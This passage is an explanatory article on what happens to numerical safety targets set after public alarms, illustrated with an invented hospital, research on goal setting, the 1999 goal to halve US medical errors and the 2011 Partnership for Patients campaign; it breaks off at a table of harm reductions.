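# What happens to numerical safety targets set after a major alarm

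## What is a numerical safety target, and why do alarms produce them?

A numerical safety target is a public promise to reduce some harm to a stated level, or by a stated proportion, before a stated date. Governments, hospitals, regulators and companies have made such promises for decades, often soon after a disaster or a shocking report. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine, which advised the country on health policy, called for medical errors to be halved within five years. Governments have promised to halve road deaths within ten years. Developers of the most capable AI systems make a related promise when they name a level of danger in advance and announce what they will do if a model reaches it. Although all these promises look precise, what they require depends a good deal on details that few people read at the time, such as the year from which the counting starts.

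### One hospital, one promise

An invented hospital admits 20,000 patients a year. Infections caught on its wards killed 60 patients in 2018, 60 in 2019 and 90 in 2020. The hospital's infection nurses had known about the danger for years. Early in 2021 a newspaper published the 2020 figure. The newspaper story is the *alarm*, a report, disaster or public warning that makes a known danger politically urgent. Within a month the director promised to halve deaths from these infections by the end of 2025. That promise is the *target*, a level of harm, or a reduction in it, promised by a set date.

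The *baseline* is the starting value and year from which people count the reduction. If the director promises to halve deaths from the 2020 figure of 90, the target is no more than 45, but if the baseline is the average of the three years, which is 70, the target is 35. The director will probably pick 2020, because 90 is the number in the newspaper. But alarms tend to follow bad years, and an ordinary year often follows a bad one. If deaths fell back to 60, the hospital would have achieved two-thirds of the promised reduction without changing anything on the wards.

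The *indicator* is the quantity people measure to judge whether the hospital has met the target. Here it might be the number of death certificates on which a doctor names a hospital-caught infection. If doctors begin to write "pneumonia" instead, the indicator will fall without anyone being saved. It also matters whether the target is a count or a rate. Ninety deaths among 20,000 admissions is 4.5 per thousand, so halving the count means 45 deaths and halving the rate means 2.25 per thousand. If the hospital grows to 25,000 admissions and records 55 deaths in 2025, its rate is 2.2 per thousand. It has met the rate target but missed the count target by ten deaths.

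Because deaths are few and slow to count, the hospital may also track a *surrogate measure*, a quantity that is easier to measure and stands in for the harm. For example, observers could report each week what share of staff clean their hands before touching a patient. A surrogate is useful only to the extent that it tracks the harm. If most of the fatal infections come from catheters, the thin tubes that doctors leave in blood vessels, hand cleaning could reach 95 percent while deaths hardly fell.

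The promise of 45 deaths is an *outcome target*. A promise to train 95 percent of the hospital's 1,200 nurses in infection control by the end of 2022 is a *process target*. The hospital can more or less guarantee the training if it has money and a timetable, and anyone can check the attendance list. But all 1,140 nurses could take the course while deaths stayed at 90. An outcome target measures the deaths themselves, but chance affects the count. Suppose the hospital halved every patient's risk, so that it should expect 45 deaths a year. If the deaths occur independently, the yearly count will have a standard deviation of about 6.7 (the square root of 45). The hospital would record more than 45 deaths in a little under half of all years, and so miss its target even though it had halved the risk.

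A *threshold* commits someone to an action once a risk or a capability reaches a stated level, whereas a target commits them to a result by a date. For example, the hospital might have a rule that a ward closes to new admissions when three of its patients catch an infection within a week. The hospital misses its target if 2025 ends with 46 deaths, however hard everybody tried. It breaks its threshold if a third infection appears that week and the ward stays open, perhaps because the hospital is full and a manager decides that the third patient probably brought the infection from home. A threshold can also fail without anyone deciding anything, because a ward that tests its patients once a month will never detect three infections in a week.

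### How an alarm turns into a number

Political scientists study alarms as "focusing events", a term John Kingdon coined in 1984. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) recount in *During Disaster*, Thomas Birkland gave the term a stricter definition in 1997. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that harm is possible, and the harm affects an identifiable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. That last condition probably matters most in leading officials to make promises, because they have to respond before they have had a chance to study the danger, prepare for it or hide it.

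Birkland's book *After Disaster* uses cases of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. Reaching the agenda does not guarantee a change in policy, and these events are called "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which will have much effect. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings in the United States capture attention but do not often lead to new policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, however, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. When policy does change, it changes within a short period, while the public and the media are still paying attention to the disaster.

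The 90 deaths in the newspaper's report about a hospital were spread over twelve months, so they were not quite a disaster in this sense. Kingdon put statistics in a separate category from focusing events. DeLeo and colleagues see no sharp distinction between the two, because bad figures that accumulate quickly can put a problem on the agenda much as a disaster does. Publishing a year's deaths in one report can have a similar effect, because readers learn of them all at once.

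In *Up and Down with Ecology*, an essay about environmental politics, Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. These stages fit what happens at the invented hospital after that morning fairly well.

In the first, the *pre-problem stage*, conditions are bad and some experts are worried, but the public is not. Downs added that conditions are usually far worse at this stage than when the public takes an interest. If that is right, some harms are already falling by the time of the alarm, and people will credit a target set then with a decline that began earlier.

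The second stage is *alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm*. People become aware of the problem and confident that society can solve it within "a relatively short time". Downs attributed this confidence partly to strong public pressure on American leaders to claim that every problem has a solution. The director's promise is an example of this stage.

The next stage is *realizing the cost of significant progress*. Halving the deaths may take single rooms, more nurses and emptier wards, and emptier wards mean cancelled operations. In Downs's account, people now discover that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit somebody, often millions of people. Full wards, for example, keep the waiting list short.

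In the fourth stage, *interest declines* because some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the subject and stop thinking about it, and others get bored. By then a different issue is usually entering its own second stage. In the fifth, the *post-problem stage*, the issue gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programs that the alarm produced almost always survive.

Downs thought only some problems go through this cycle. They tend to hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and lack lasting drama. Hospital infections have all three traits. In the invented hospital, they kill fewer than one in 200 patients, one at a time and out of sight.

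Downs and Birkland were explaining attention and policy change rather than numerical targets, but their accounts partly explain the form these targets take. In Downs's second stage, a leader has to say that the problem can be solved soon, before anyone knows the cost. A promise to halve the harm suits that position because a leader can make it before anyone has properly counted the harm, and nobody will ask for a study showing that 50 percent is feasible and 60 percent is not. A round fraction also leaves the method open, so surgeons and accountants who would fight over single rooms can all agree to halve deaths. A five-year deadline sounds urgent but doesn't require anyone to show results while the issue is still in the news.

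The leader promises to meet the target in the second stage, the expense becomes clear in the third, and the target falls due in the fourth or fifth, when few outsiders are checking. The newspaper that broke the story in 2021 may well not follow up in 2026.

Downs based his issue-attention cycle on his own perception of events rather than on data, as Peters and Hogwood (1985) pointed out in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. To test the idea, they coded 2,071 changes between 1933 and 1982 in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade of organizational activity, which came during the peak of public concern or immediately after it. Activity then fell only partway. In the areas where the data allowed a comparison, it was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. This is indirect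 evidence, because reorganizing an agency is not the same as reducing a harm, but it suggests that a target can outlast the public's interest if somebody still has the job of pursuing it.

### The case for a number, and the case against

The main scientific support for setting numbers comes from the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who spent decades studying goals at work. Even their critics accept that people given specific, challenging goals outperform people told to do their best. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) describes hundreds of experiments with this result, involving thousands of participants on four continents. Locke and Latham also argued that performance rises in a straight line with the difficulty of the goal, provided that the person is committed to it, can reach it and has no conflicting goals.

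Later work reached similar conclusions. *Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017) analyzed 384 effect sizes from 141 papers on randomized trials and found that goals worked best when they were difficult but achievable, and when people set them publicly and as a group. Another meta-analysis, *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, found that tracking progress helped more when people physically recorded the results and reported them in public.

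Most of this evidence concerns individuals and their own actions. A hospital can fail to meet each of Locke and Latham's conditions without anyone behaving badly. The director who made the promise leaves in 2023, and the commitment is lost. Perhaps nobody knows how to halve the deaths, so the hospital never had the ability. The hospital also has a waiting-time target, which conflicts with the safety target because it encourages fuller wards.

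Two other arguments for a number don't depend on experiments. The first is that a number helps departments coordinate. If catheters cause 50 of the 90 deaths, ending every other kind of infection would still leave the hospital above its target of 45, so the finance department can see that catheters have to come first. It couldn't work that out from a target of "far fewer deaths". The second is that a number makes the director accountable. A director who promised only "far fewer deaths" could claim success at 75, which a promise of 45 by the end of 2025 would prevent.

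Ordóñez and colleagues accept that goals have benefits, but they argue that managers prescribe them as if they were harmless, when the side effects are serious and predictable. The first side effect is narrow attention. In one experiment they cite, students proofread a paragraph containing errors of grammar and content. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those given a goal for only one. Their deadliest example is the Ford Pinto, which Ford set out to build "under 2000 pounds and under $2,000" for sale in 1970. By their account, managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed. Ford met its goals for weight, price and speed to market, but the car could catch fire on impact.

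People can also ease off once they reach a goal. The same article describes a study of New York taxi drivers, which found that those with a daily earnings goal went home early on rainy days, when fares were plentiful. Staff at a hospital that reached 45 deaths in 2024 might relax similarly. People who will be judged by a goal also have a reason to set an easy one.

The article also describes two forms of cheating. One is reaching the number by illegitimate means. When Sears gave its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, they overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. The other is misreporting the number. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004), people with unmet goals were more likely to behave unethically than people trying to do their best, whether or not money was at stake. The effect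 was particularly strong among those who had fallen just short. A hospital with 47 deaths in the last week of December 2025 is in that position, and could meet its target by falsifying two death certificates.

Locke and Latham replied that the critics were relying on anecdotes, and asked whether the cheating result was typical. In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) conceded that it was not, but argued that the absence of cheating from the literature proved little because few researchers had run experiments in which cheating was possible. That seems a fair but incomplete answer. In *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019) later found in laboratory and field studies that goals for outcomes encouraged unethical behavior, more so when they were difficult, while goals for learning reduced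 it without lowering performance. For the hospital, a learning goal might be to find out by the end of 2021 which procedures cause the most infections.

The critics' company stories show that goals can do damage, but not how often, because nobody counted the firms whose goals did none. The other side's experiments on anagrams or electricity use, however many there are, cannot settle whether a national promise to halve a kind of death will save lives over ten years. Both literatures do support the modest conclusion that effort moves toward whatever people measure, so the effect of a safety target depends mostly on its indicator.

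### Four things that can happen to a target

When its date arrives, a target ends in one of four ways. If the invented hospital records 44 deaths in 2025, counted the same way as in 2020, it has *met* the target. If it records 62, and the director publishes that figure beside the original target of 45 and admits the failure, the hospital has *missed the target openly*.

With the same 62 deaths, the hospital has *redefined* the target if the director announces that the deadline was always meant to be 2030, or that the target covers only deaths that doctors judge preventable. *Drift* is a change to a target's date, baseline, indicator, scope or force that makes it easier to meet, although some revisions correct real mistakes. If the 2025 annual report leaves out the subject, the hospital has *dropped* the target. If it has also stopped counting deaths, nobody can work out afterwards whether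 there were 62 or 44.

A single target can have more than one of these outcomes, such as when an institution misses a date and then quietly extends it. Some targets that look met turn out to have had a different outcome when somebody compares the final report with the original promise. That comparison is possible only if the original wording and counting method have both survived.

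## Was the 1999 goal of halving medical errors met?

The goal was probably not met, although nobody can prove it. It never had a method for counting errors, and nobody knew how many medical errors American hospitals made in 1999 or in 2004, when the five-year deadline passed. The evidence consists of the opinions of experts who helped set the goal and studies in which nurses and doctors read samples of hospital records, mostly from after the deadline.

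### How two studies became 98,000 deaths

The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), released in November 1999, raised the alarm by estimating that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Even the lower figure, it noted, exceeded annual deaths from motor vehicle accidents (43,458), breast cancer (42,297) or AIDS (16,516).

Nobody had counted these deaths. The committee extrapolated from two studies in which reviewers read patients' records and looked for adverse events, meaning harm that medical care caused, whether or not anyone could have prevented it. The upper figure comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which covered more than 30,000 randomly chosen discharges from 51 hospitals in New York State in 1984. The Institute of Medicine's chapter on the scale of the problem contains the inputs, and multiplying them reproduces the total:

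33.6 million admissions × 3.7% with an adverse event × 13.6% of those events fatal × 58% preventable ≈ 98,000 deaths

The calculation starts with 33.6 million admissions, the national total for 1997, which yield about 1.24 million adverse events, about 169,000 of them fatal. Counting 58 percent of those deaths as preventable gives roughly 98,000. This assumes that the preventable share is the same for fatal events as for all adverse events, most of which caused disability lasting less than six months. The share among fatal events could easily differ.

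The lower figure, 44,000, is harder to reconstruct. It comes from *Incidence and Types of Adverse Events and Negligent Care* (Thomas, Studdert and colleagues, 2000), which applied similar methods to 15,000 discharges from Utah and Colorado hospitals in 1992. Reviewers found adverse events in 2.9 percent of admissions. They classed 53 percent of the events as preventable, and 6.6 percent of all the events led to death. The same multiplication gives about 34,000 deaths, and it reaches 44,000 only if about 68 percent of the fatal events were preventable. The national figure is also based on a small sample, with 459 adverse events and about 30 deaths.

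Sox and Woloshin (2000), in *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, checked the cited studies and could not confirm either figure, 44,000 or 98,000 deaths. They accepted the rates of adverse events, but found that the original researchers had not defined a preventable adverse event or formally tested whether reviewers agreed about preventability. They called the methods behind the 98,000 figure highly subjective and could not establish how the committee had reached 44,000.

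Other experts thought the range was too low. Reviewers could find only errors written in the record, ignored injuries below a certain severity, and classed an event as preventable only if two of them agreed.

A goal that ran from 1999 to 2004 needed a baseline for 1999, but the two studies used data from 1984 and 1992. Multiplying each study's rate of adverse events by the share that were fatal gives a death rate of about 0.5 percent of patients in New York in 1984 and 0.19 percent in Utah and Colorado in 1992. The committee listed changes in health care over time as one possible reason for such differences, along with differences between the states' patients and hospitals. If time explains nearly all of the gap, the rate of these deaths had already fallen by more than half before the goal was set.

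### Half of what?

The committee wrote that, given what people already knew about the problem, it would be irresponsible to expect "anything less than a 50 percent reduction in ...". In a short brief for the public, the Institute of Medicine called this a "minimum goal", reasoning that the know-how to prevent many of these mistakes already existed.

The goal was to halve errors, although the alarm was about deaths. The committee defined an error as failing to complete a planned action as intended or using a wrong plan, and most errors hurt nobody. In one study it cited, researchers found 530 errors in 10,070 medication orders at an urban teaching hospital. More than half involved a missing dose, and five led to a preventable injury. The hospital could have halved its errors by preventing missing doses, and all five injuries might still have happened.

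Researchers also did not agree on how to count errors. The 530 errors amount to 53 per thousand orders, while researchers who examined 289,411 orders at another teaching hospital found about three per thousand. A 17-fold difference in carelessness is hard to believe, so the two teams were probably counting different things. Staff reports would have been an even worse indicator. In one study of 54 patients harmed by drugs, staff had filed a report or called the hospital's hotline about only three.

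The committee wrote that health care had "no focal point" for safety, unlike aviation and workplace safety, which each had an agency that set priorities and monitored progress. It therefore asked Congress to create a Center for Patient Safety inside the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the federal body that funds research on medical care. The center would set national goals, track progress and report every year to the president and Congress. Its budget would start at $30 million to $35 million and grow to at least $100 million. The committee also wanted every state to collect standardized reports of adverse events that caused death or serious harm.

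The 50 percent goal was a proposal from the Institute of Medicine, a private nonprofit with no authority over any hospital. No hospital, agency or minister had agreed to it, and the body that was supposed to measure progress did not exist.

Even so, the early response was energetic. The Clinton administration set up a task force and ordered federal health agencies to adopt proven methods of reducing errors. Congress held seven hearings in three months and gave AHRQ $50 million for research. *To Err is Human – To Delay is Deadly* (Consumer Reports, 2009) cites a survey in which more than half of Americans had heard of the 1999 report within weeks. When the institute published a sequel in March 2001, hardly anyone noticed, much as Downs's attention cycle would predict. By the 2004 deadline, Congress had not passed any bill to create a national system for reporting errors.

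### The verdict at the deadline

Two members of the committee publicly assessed the results. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who had also worked on the New York study, did so with Karen Davis, president of the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation. Relias Media's *Slow progress made in preventing medical errors* reported that they had seen nothing close to a 50 percent reduction and could claim only progress. In a PBS interview at about the same time, Leape said patients were safer but "not a whole lot safer".

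The fuller assessment, *Five Years After To Err Is Human*, appeared in May 2005. In it, Leape and Donald Berwick argued that the report had changed how doctors and managers thought about errors, and that hospitals had begun to adopt safer practices. Berwick, the other committee member, ran the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which trained hospitals in such practices. But they found progress "frustratingly slow" and its overall effect hard to see in national statistics. There was no comprehensive national monitoring. AHRQ had tried to estimate improvement from existing measures and had found little, but it relied largely on insurance claims, which are a poor way to detect changes in the quality of care.

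The figures in Leape and Berwick's article show what committed hospitals could do with particular procedures, not what the average hospital in the country could do. Two hospital programs that enforced a protocol for central venous lines, which are catheters in large veins, cut infections from the lines by 92 and 95 percent. Computerized drug ordering cut medication errors by 81 percent. If every hospital had matched results like these, 50 percent would have been a modest goal. But the results came from places that were already working hard on safety, and several reached Leape and Berwick in private letters rather than published studies. The two authors acknowledged that few large controlled studies existed.

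Leape and Berwick mostly blamed the culture of medicine. Doctors train to rely on their own skill, and many saw standard procedures as a threat to their autonomy. A patient's care might involve people from dozens of specialties. Fear of lawsuits discouraged staff from discussing mistakes, and few chief executives or boards treated safety as a real priority.

Their account also includes more concrete causes. Hospitals could usually bill for the extra treatment a patient needed after an injury, so an error could bring in money. Insurers sometimes refused to pay for services that prevented errors, such as clinics where nurses supervise patients on blood thinners. There were few measures of safety. In 2004, three years after the funding began, the government reserved almost all of AHRQ's patient-safety research money for studies of information technology. The cultural explanation may well be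 correct, but it is hard to test, and doctors' attitudes were already familiar in 1999. Congress and insurers could have changed the payment rules and supplied the missing measures within five years.

Leape and Berwick also misstated the institute's goal in the article, describing it as a 90 percent reduction in preventable injuries. The committee, on which both had served, had called for a 50 percent reduction in errors. They may have been thinking of a newer list of proposed goals, discussed in the same article, that included a 90 percent cut in hospital infections. The mistake suggests that nobody was checking results against the goal as originally written, though it was not drift, since the misstated goal was harder to meet.

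The size of the problem was no more certain by 2008, when Leape said, "The unsettling fact is that no one knows." Consumer Reports quoted the remark when it gave the country a failing grade.

### What reviewers found in later records

Reading patients' records is slow, but it detects far more harm than insurance claims or staff reports do. Nurses usually begin by searching each record for "triggers", clues that something went wrong. A dose of naloxone, for example, may mean the patient received too much of an opioid. Doctors then decide whether medical care caused harm and whether better care would have prevented it.

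One later review, *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (Landrigan and colleagues, 2010), covers the years around the deadline. The researchers drew a random sample of ten North Carolina hospitals and took 100 admissions from each quarter between January 2002 and December 2007. Separate teams of nurses from inside and outside the hospitals read the records in random order, so that a gradual change in the reviewers' habits would not look like a change in safety. They found no significant fall in the overall rate of harm. Halving errors in five years at a steady pace would have required a cut of about 13 percent a year, and a decline of that size should have been under way during the first three years of the study. The study covers only ten hospitals in one state, so it cannot establish what happened nationally, but it is the best evidence available for the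 period.

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), the department's internal watchdog, published the first national rate of patient harm in 2010, six years after the deadline. Reviewers examined the records of 780 patients discharged from hospital in October 2008, all of them on Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly serves people aged 65 and over. They found that 27 percent had suffered harm, which implied 267,710 people nationally in a single month, and that the hospitals had identified only 14 percent of the harm, according to Dorrill's (2022) slides for the president's science advisers. The office repeated the review with 770 patients discharged in October 2018 (HFMA, *25% of Medicare patients suffer clinical harm in the hospital*), and HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) put the rate at 25 percent. With samples of this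 size, chance alone could easily account for a difference of two percentage points.

Bates and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*, reviewed 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals during 2018. They found 978 adverse events. Reactions to drugs were the most common type, at 39 percent. Almost a third of the events were serious, meaning they led to substantial treatment or a prolonged recovery.

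| Records reviewed | What counted as harm | Patients harmed | Harm judged preventable |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1984 | Injury that prolonged the stay or left a disability at discharge | 3.7% | 58% |
| Utah and Colorado, 1992 (Thomas and colleagues) | Similar to New York | 2.9% | 53% |
| Medicare patients, October 2008 (Dorrill) | Lasting or serious harm, plus temporary harm that needed treatment | 27% | 44% |
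| Medicare patients, October 2018 (HHS OIG) | As in 2008 | 25% | 43% |
| Massachusetts, 2018 (Bates and colleagues) | Injury that needed extra monitoring, treatment or hospital care, or caused death | 23.6% | 22.7% |

The rate for 2018 is six or seven times the rate for 1984, probably mostly because later studies used a broader definition of harm. The New York reviewers counted an injury only if it prolonged the patient's stay or left a disability at discharge. The Massachusetts study, as NEJM Journal Watch noted, counted injuries that required only additional monitoring. The inspector general's reviewers included temporary harm, which Public Citizen's *Patient Harm Remains Pervasive in Hospitalized Medicare Patients* describes as harm that needed medical treatment but did not extend the stay, cause permanent damage or require life-saving care. Excluding temporary harm lowers the 2018 rate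 from 25 percent to 12 percent. The inspector general also studied Medicare patients, who are much older than the average hospital patient and have more that can go wrong. Modern reviewers also search for triggers more systematically, so they may find harm that the New York team would have missed.

Even specialists can present these numbers confusingly. AHRQ PSNet's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), a note on a federal patient-safety website, gives the 2008 rate as 13.5 percent, which leaves out temporary harm, but gives the 2018 result as 12 percent with adverse events and a further 13 percent with temporary harm. Comparing a figure that includes temporary harm with one that leaves it out is misleading. Going from 13.5 to 25 percent would suggest that harm had nearly doubled, while going from the inspector general's original 27 percent to 12 would suggest that hospitals had more than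 halved it.

The Massachusetts study alone could support either answer. In New York in 1984, about 2.1 percent of patients had a preventable adverse event (58 percent of the 3.7 percent who had any adverse event). In Massachusetts, Bates and colleagues found at least one preventable adverse event in 6.8 percent of admissions, about three times the New York rate, but a serious one in only 1.0 percent, about half. The serious-event figure gives the fairer comparison because the New York reviewers had left out the mildest injuries. It still compares different states, 34 years apart, and gives no rate for 1999 or 2004.

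The main evidence that hospitals did become safer comes from Eldridge and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that adverse event rates in US hospitals fell between 2010 and 2019. They tracked the same list of complications each year, which makes their trend more trustworthy than any comparison between separate chart reviews. But hospitals may have reduced the listed complications while other kinds of harm continued, which would be compatible with the inspector general's nearly flat totals. The data also begin six years after the 2004 deadline, so they cannot show that hospitals met the goal. They do suggest that the committee was right to think hospitals could reduce some of the harm, but too optimistic about how soon they would do it.

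### Whose deaths were preventable?

All these studies rely on doctors' judgments, made after the event, about whether better care would have prevented the harm. In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published an influential challenge to such judgments. They asked doctors to review the records of 111 patients who had died in seven Veterans Affairs hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the reviewers thought that optimal care could have prevented 22.7 percent of the deaths, but that only 6 percent were "probably or definitely preventable". Hayward and Hofer then estimated that 0.5 percent of the patients would have lived for at least three months in good cognitive health if their care had been optimal. Newspapers used the results to estimate a national total of 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year.

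Leape (2001), in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, replied that it was ethically indefensible to treat an error as less important because the patient was dying anyway. He also thought the three-month estimate irrelevant to safety, because errors are studied to protect the next patient, who may not be dying. His statistical objections were strong. The patients were elderly veterans from hospitals that had agreed to take part, only 62 of the 111 records had more than one reviewer, and 6 percent of 111 is seven people. He added that 6 percent was close to the 8 percent of deaths that the New York study had found preventable, so he read the veterans' study as supporting the institute's range.

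Leape was defending his own research, but he had a good case about the 6 percent. His argument about dying patients is weaker, at least as a defense of the famous estimate. The committee had compared deaths from errors with deaths from car crashes and breast cancer, which kill many people who would otherwise have lived for decades. That comparison makes life expectancy relevant. According to AHRQ PSNet, a later meta-analysis estimated about 22,000 preventable hospital deaths a year in the United States, only about 7,150 of them among patients with a life expectancy of more than three months.

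Reviewers also disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier judgments. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a study of patients who had died in hospital, a committee reviewed the same records twice. Its members were fairly consistent about whether an adverse event had occurred, but much less so about whether it was preventable. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, 13 physicians rated deaths on a scale from 0 to 100, with four ratings for each case. The reliability of a single reviewer was 0.14, which means only about a seventh of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between cases. Averaging the ratings of four reviewers was considerably more reliable.

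Disagreement of this kind makes an estimate less precise and, because most hospital deaths are not preventable, also tends to push it up. If 30 of 1,000 deaths were preventable, and reviewers identified all 30 but also misjudged 3 percent of the other 970, they would report 59 preventable deaths, nearly twice the real number. A study with more reviewers per case might therefore find fewer preventable deaths even if no hospital had improved.

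Reviewers in the Massachusetts study found seven deaths from adverse events and judged one of them preventable. If the institute's range had still applied in 2018, a sample of that size should have contained between four and eight preventable deaths, so one looks like a large improvement. But each death in the sample represents about 12,000 nationally at 1997 admission levels, and the national estimate would have doubled if the reviewers had judged one more of the seven deaths preventable.

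Changes in what reviewers consider preventable could alter the measured rate of preventable harm by more than the 50 percent target. The New York reviewers judged 58 percent of adverse events preventable and the Massachusetts reviewers 22.7 percent. If a panel applied the second proportion to the events found in New York, preventable harm would fall by about 60 percent, and the country would appear to have met its goal even though no fewer patients had been harmed. Part of that difference must come from the wider definition of harm used in 2018, which includes many drug reactions that nobody could have foreseen. Changing standards can also raise the measured rate. Once some hospitals had nearly eliminated infections from central lines, doctors had reason to call such infections preventable everywhere, so recorded preventable harm could rise while patients became safer.

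Reviewers can identify total harm more consistently than preventable harm, so one option is to look for a fall in the total. If 58 percent of adverse events were preventable, halving those would have cut the total by 29 percent, and Landrigan and colleagues would have had a reasonable chance of detecting at least the later part of that fall. If the true share was nearer 23 percent, the total would have fallen by only about 11 percent, which their review of ten hospitals could easily have missed. The case that the country missed its goal rests on the flat trend in North Carolina, the lack of any visible national improvement by 2005, and the judgment of committee members who had good reason to want a better result. That case is fairly strong, but a baseline count in 1999 would have made it much easier to establish.

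## What happened to later patient-safety targets?

When the US government set its next big patient-safety target, in 2011, it paid for the national count that the 1999 goal had lacked. By that count, hospitals came within a percentage point of the target. They missed a companion target for readmissions by a wide margin. Later targets have been harder to judge, partly because the official count stops in 2017.

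### How 40 percent became 17.6 percent

In April 2011 the Department of Health and Human Services launched the Partnership for Patients, a national campaign against hospital-acquired conditions, which patients develop while in hospital for something else. Its Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) managed the campaign. In CMS's *Partnership for Patients to Improve Care and Lower Costs for Americans* (2011), the department promised that by the end of 2013 preventable hospital-acquired conditions would be 40 percent below their 2010 level, and readmissions 20 percent below. It expected to save more than 60,000 lives in three years and offered up to $1 billion in funding. Donald Berwick, then the head of CMS, had sat on the committee behind the 1999 goal.

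The target was a 40 percent reduction in preventable hospital-acquired conditions, but nobody planned to count those separately. Officials instead used the inspector general's estimate that 44 percent of harm in hospitals was preventable. Preventing 40 percent of that 44 percent would reduce all hospital-acquired conditions by 17.6 percent. The government's commissioned evaluation, *Project Evaluation Activity in Support of Partnership for Patients* (Fornango, Tignini and colleagues, 2015), calls this the "operational interpretation" of the 40 percent goal.

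AHRQ's *Saving Lives and Saving Money* reports that hospital-acquired conditions fell 17 percent, from 145 per 1,000 discharges in 2010 to 121 in 2014. The campaign missed its target of about 120, but by too little to matter in practice.

AJMC's *CMS Pledges $347 Million Towards Reducing Patient Harm and Readmissions*, a news report, converted the result back into a 39 percent fall in preventable harm. That figure depends on the estimate that 44 percent of harm was preventable. If the share were 58 percent, as the New York reviewers thought in 1984, the same result would be a 29 percent fall. If it were 22.7 percent, as reviewers found in Massachusetts in 2018, the fall would be 75 percent.

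The deadline also drifted. The department had promised the reduction by the end of 2013, but the evaluators and AHRQ both judged it by the 2014 rate. This made no difference to the outcome, because the rate was 121 in both years.

Readmissions fell by much less than the promised 20 percent. Fornango and colleagues found that they fell by 5.6 percent among patients in traditional Medicare between 2010 and 2014. The data for other patients, which ran only to 2013, showed no decrease.

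In 2011, AHRQ's planners estimated from published research that American hospitals saw 5.98 million of these conditions a year, and they aimed for about 1.04 million fewer. AHRQ later measured the 2010 total and found 4.76 million. Some of the individual estimates had been far off. The planners had assumed 250,000 pressure ulcers, or bedsores, but the measured figure was 1.32 million. AHRQ compared the 2014 count of 3.96 million with the measured baseline. This avoided overstating the improvement, because using the original estimate would have shown a fall of 34 percent, nearly twice what the target required.

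### Did the campaign cause the fall?

CMS hired 26 "hospital engagement networks" to recruit hospitals and teach them safer practices. In February 2013 it announced that early elective deliveries (births that doctors bring forward without a medical reason) had dropped by 48 percent among 681 hospitals in 20 of the networks. The 26 networks included more than 3,700 hospitals in total.

The physicians Peter Pronovost and Ashish Jha objected to claims of this kind in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 2014. PNHP, a group that campaigns for single-payer health insurance, reproduces their article in its commentary *CMMI blows a billion dollars on a flawed study*. They argued that CMS had compared one point before the program with one point after it, without choosing the periods in advance or using a comparison group. Each network could define its own measures, and CMS had announced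 benefits before any outside review. The program had cost nearly $1 billion, about three times AHRQ's annual budget. They wrote that for that money CMS could have randomly chosen which hospitals joined early and which joined late, or at least tracked the same measures over time in hospitals inside and outside the networks.

The officials replied in November. In *Did Hospital Engagement Networks Actually Improve Care?*, Conway, Wagner and colleagues (2014) said that the program did have an independent evaluation and that its first report was already public. This was true, but it did not answer the main criticism. According to the extract that PNHP reproduces, the evaluators had found clear evidence of improvement in five of 11 areas of harm and mixed evidence in the other six. They could not yet tell how much of the improvement was due to the campaign.

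The 2015 evaluation came closer to what Pronovost and Jha had wanted. About 28 percent of general hospitals had never joined a network, so Fornango and colleagues could compare them with the hospitals that had. Harm fell in both groups, usually by about the same amount. The evaluators also looked for a change in the national trend when the campaign began but detected none. A single straight line fitted the decline in the overall harm rate from 2010 to 2013. In many areas, harm had begun to fall before the campaign, which is not surprising, since the designers had picked harms that hospitals already knew how to reduce.

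The evaluators called the evidence on the networks inconclusive. They suggested that the campaign may have worked at all hospitals, since those outside the networks could attend many of the same events, faced the same payment rules and may have copied their competitors. They also suggested that hospitals in the networks may have received a great deal of advice with no measurable benefit. The statistics cannot rule out either explanation. On overall harm, the evaluators could report only that they had found no evidence of a large effect, but they defined large as 20 percent or more, and the entire national fall was 17 percent.

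A country can nearly meet a target even if the program behind it achieves little. The target covered the whole country, where payment reform, electronic records and older safety campaigns were also working toward the same goal. This hardly matters to patients, but it matters a good deal to a government deciding whether to spend another billion dollars in the same way.

### Which harms fell?

AHRQ published goals and results for each type of harm, and the differences between them are much larger than the gap between 17 and 17.6 percent.

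| Type of harm | Planned fall, 2010–2014 | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|
| Bloodstream infections from central lines | 25% | 72% |
| Blood clots after surgery | 20% | 43% |
| Urinary infections from catheters | 20% | 38% |
| Pressure ulcers | 25% | 23% |
| Reactions to drugs | 25% | 16% |
| Patient falls | 12.5% | 0% |
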